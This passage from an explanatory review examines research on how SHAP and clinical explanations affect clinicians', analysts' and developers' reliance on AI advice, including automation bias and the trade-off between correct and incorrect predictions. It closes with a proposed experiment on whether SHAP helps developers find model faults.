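Clinicians generally like SHAP. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 15 clinical studies, 12 of which used SHAP, and found that opinions were mostly positive and never negative. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and their colleagues also strongly supported it, although one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was.

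*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured behaviour as well as opinion. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for surgery before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP alone or no explanation. Senior clinicians moved, on average, 34% of the way towards the advice when they saw the result alone, 57% with SHAP and 73% with SHAP plus a clinical explanation. The study didn't measure whether the advice was right, so these results don't show whether the explanations improved decisions.

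*Augmentation or erosion?* defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding evidence against them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of this risk because confidence rose but accuracy did not. That pattern alone doesn't establish automation bias, since people could feel surer of decisions they would have made anyway. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) takes a more direct approach by counting separately how often people follow correct advice, follow incorrect advice, override correct advice and override incorrect advice.

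Some evidence suggests that clinicians who used SHAP relied on the model too much. In a thesis on decisions about whether to admit COVID-19 patients, Orlowska found that clinicians who saw SHAP or a tree-based explanation followed the model 86% of the time, although only half of its predictions were correct. They therefore followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions. These figures don't show that the explanations caused the over-reliance, since the clinicians might have followed the model just as often without them.

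A larger experiment measured the effect of explanations separately for correct and incorrect AI advice, though it isn't known to have used SHAP. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, analyzed 3,855 diagnostic decisions from 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was correct and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. (Another draft by Khanna and colleagues reports a gain of 6.3 points.) Using the 4.3 and 4.6 figures, the two effects cancel out if the AI is right about 52% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 3.4 points, but they would still lower it when the AI is wrong, which is when a human check matters most.

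The same pattern could explain some of the null results for SHAP. Fraud analysts review the transactions that are hardest for the model to classify. SHAP could improve their decisions when the model's score is correct and worsen them when it is wrong, and the two effects could largely cancel out. Researchers could check this by reporting SHAP's effect separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

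The timing of an explanation may matter too. In a skin disease trial published in August 2026, which also didn't use SHAP, people relied more on the AI if they saw its explanation before forming their own view, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). A lender could therefore ask staff to record a first judgement before opening the SHAP chart.

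### Developers looking for faults

These experiments mostly test people who review one case at a time, often under time pressure. A developer looking for a fault in a model can instead examine thousands of explanations, rerun the model and inspect the data. A strange attribution may help the developer find the fault, as when SHAP plots exposed the swapped operating rooms in the hospital data.

Weerts and colleagues cite an experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations of this kind made people significantly better at predicting a model's output. That skill is probably more useful to a developer than to a fraud analyst, who has to predict fraud rather than the model's output.

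Data scientists, too, tend to misuse and over-rely on tools like SHAP, according to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), which cites a study by Kaur and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) says that people who have spent a long time building a model may accept an explanation because it fits what they already believe.

The hospital researchers had swapped the room labels themselves, so they knew where to look. In a fair test, researchers would hide faults in several models and randomly assign developers to use SHAP, a simpler tool such as permutation importance, or neither. They would then count the faults each group finds and the false alarms it raises.
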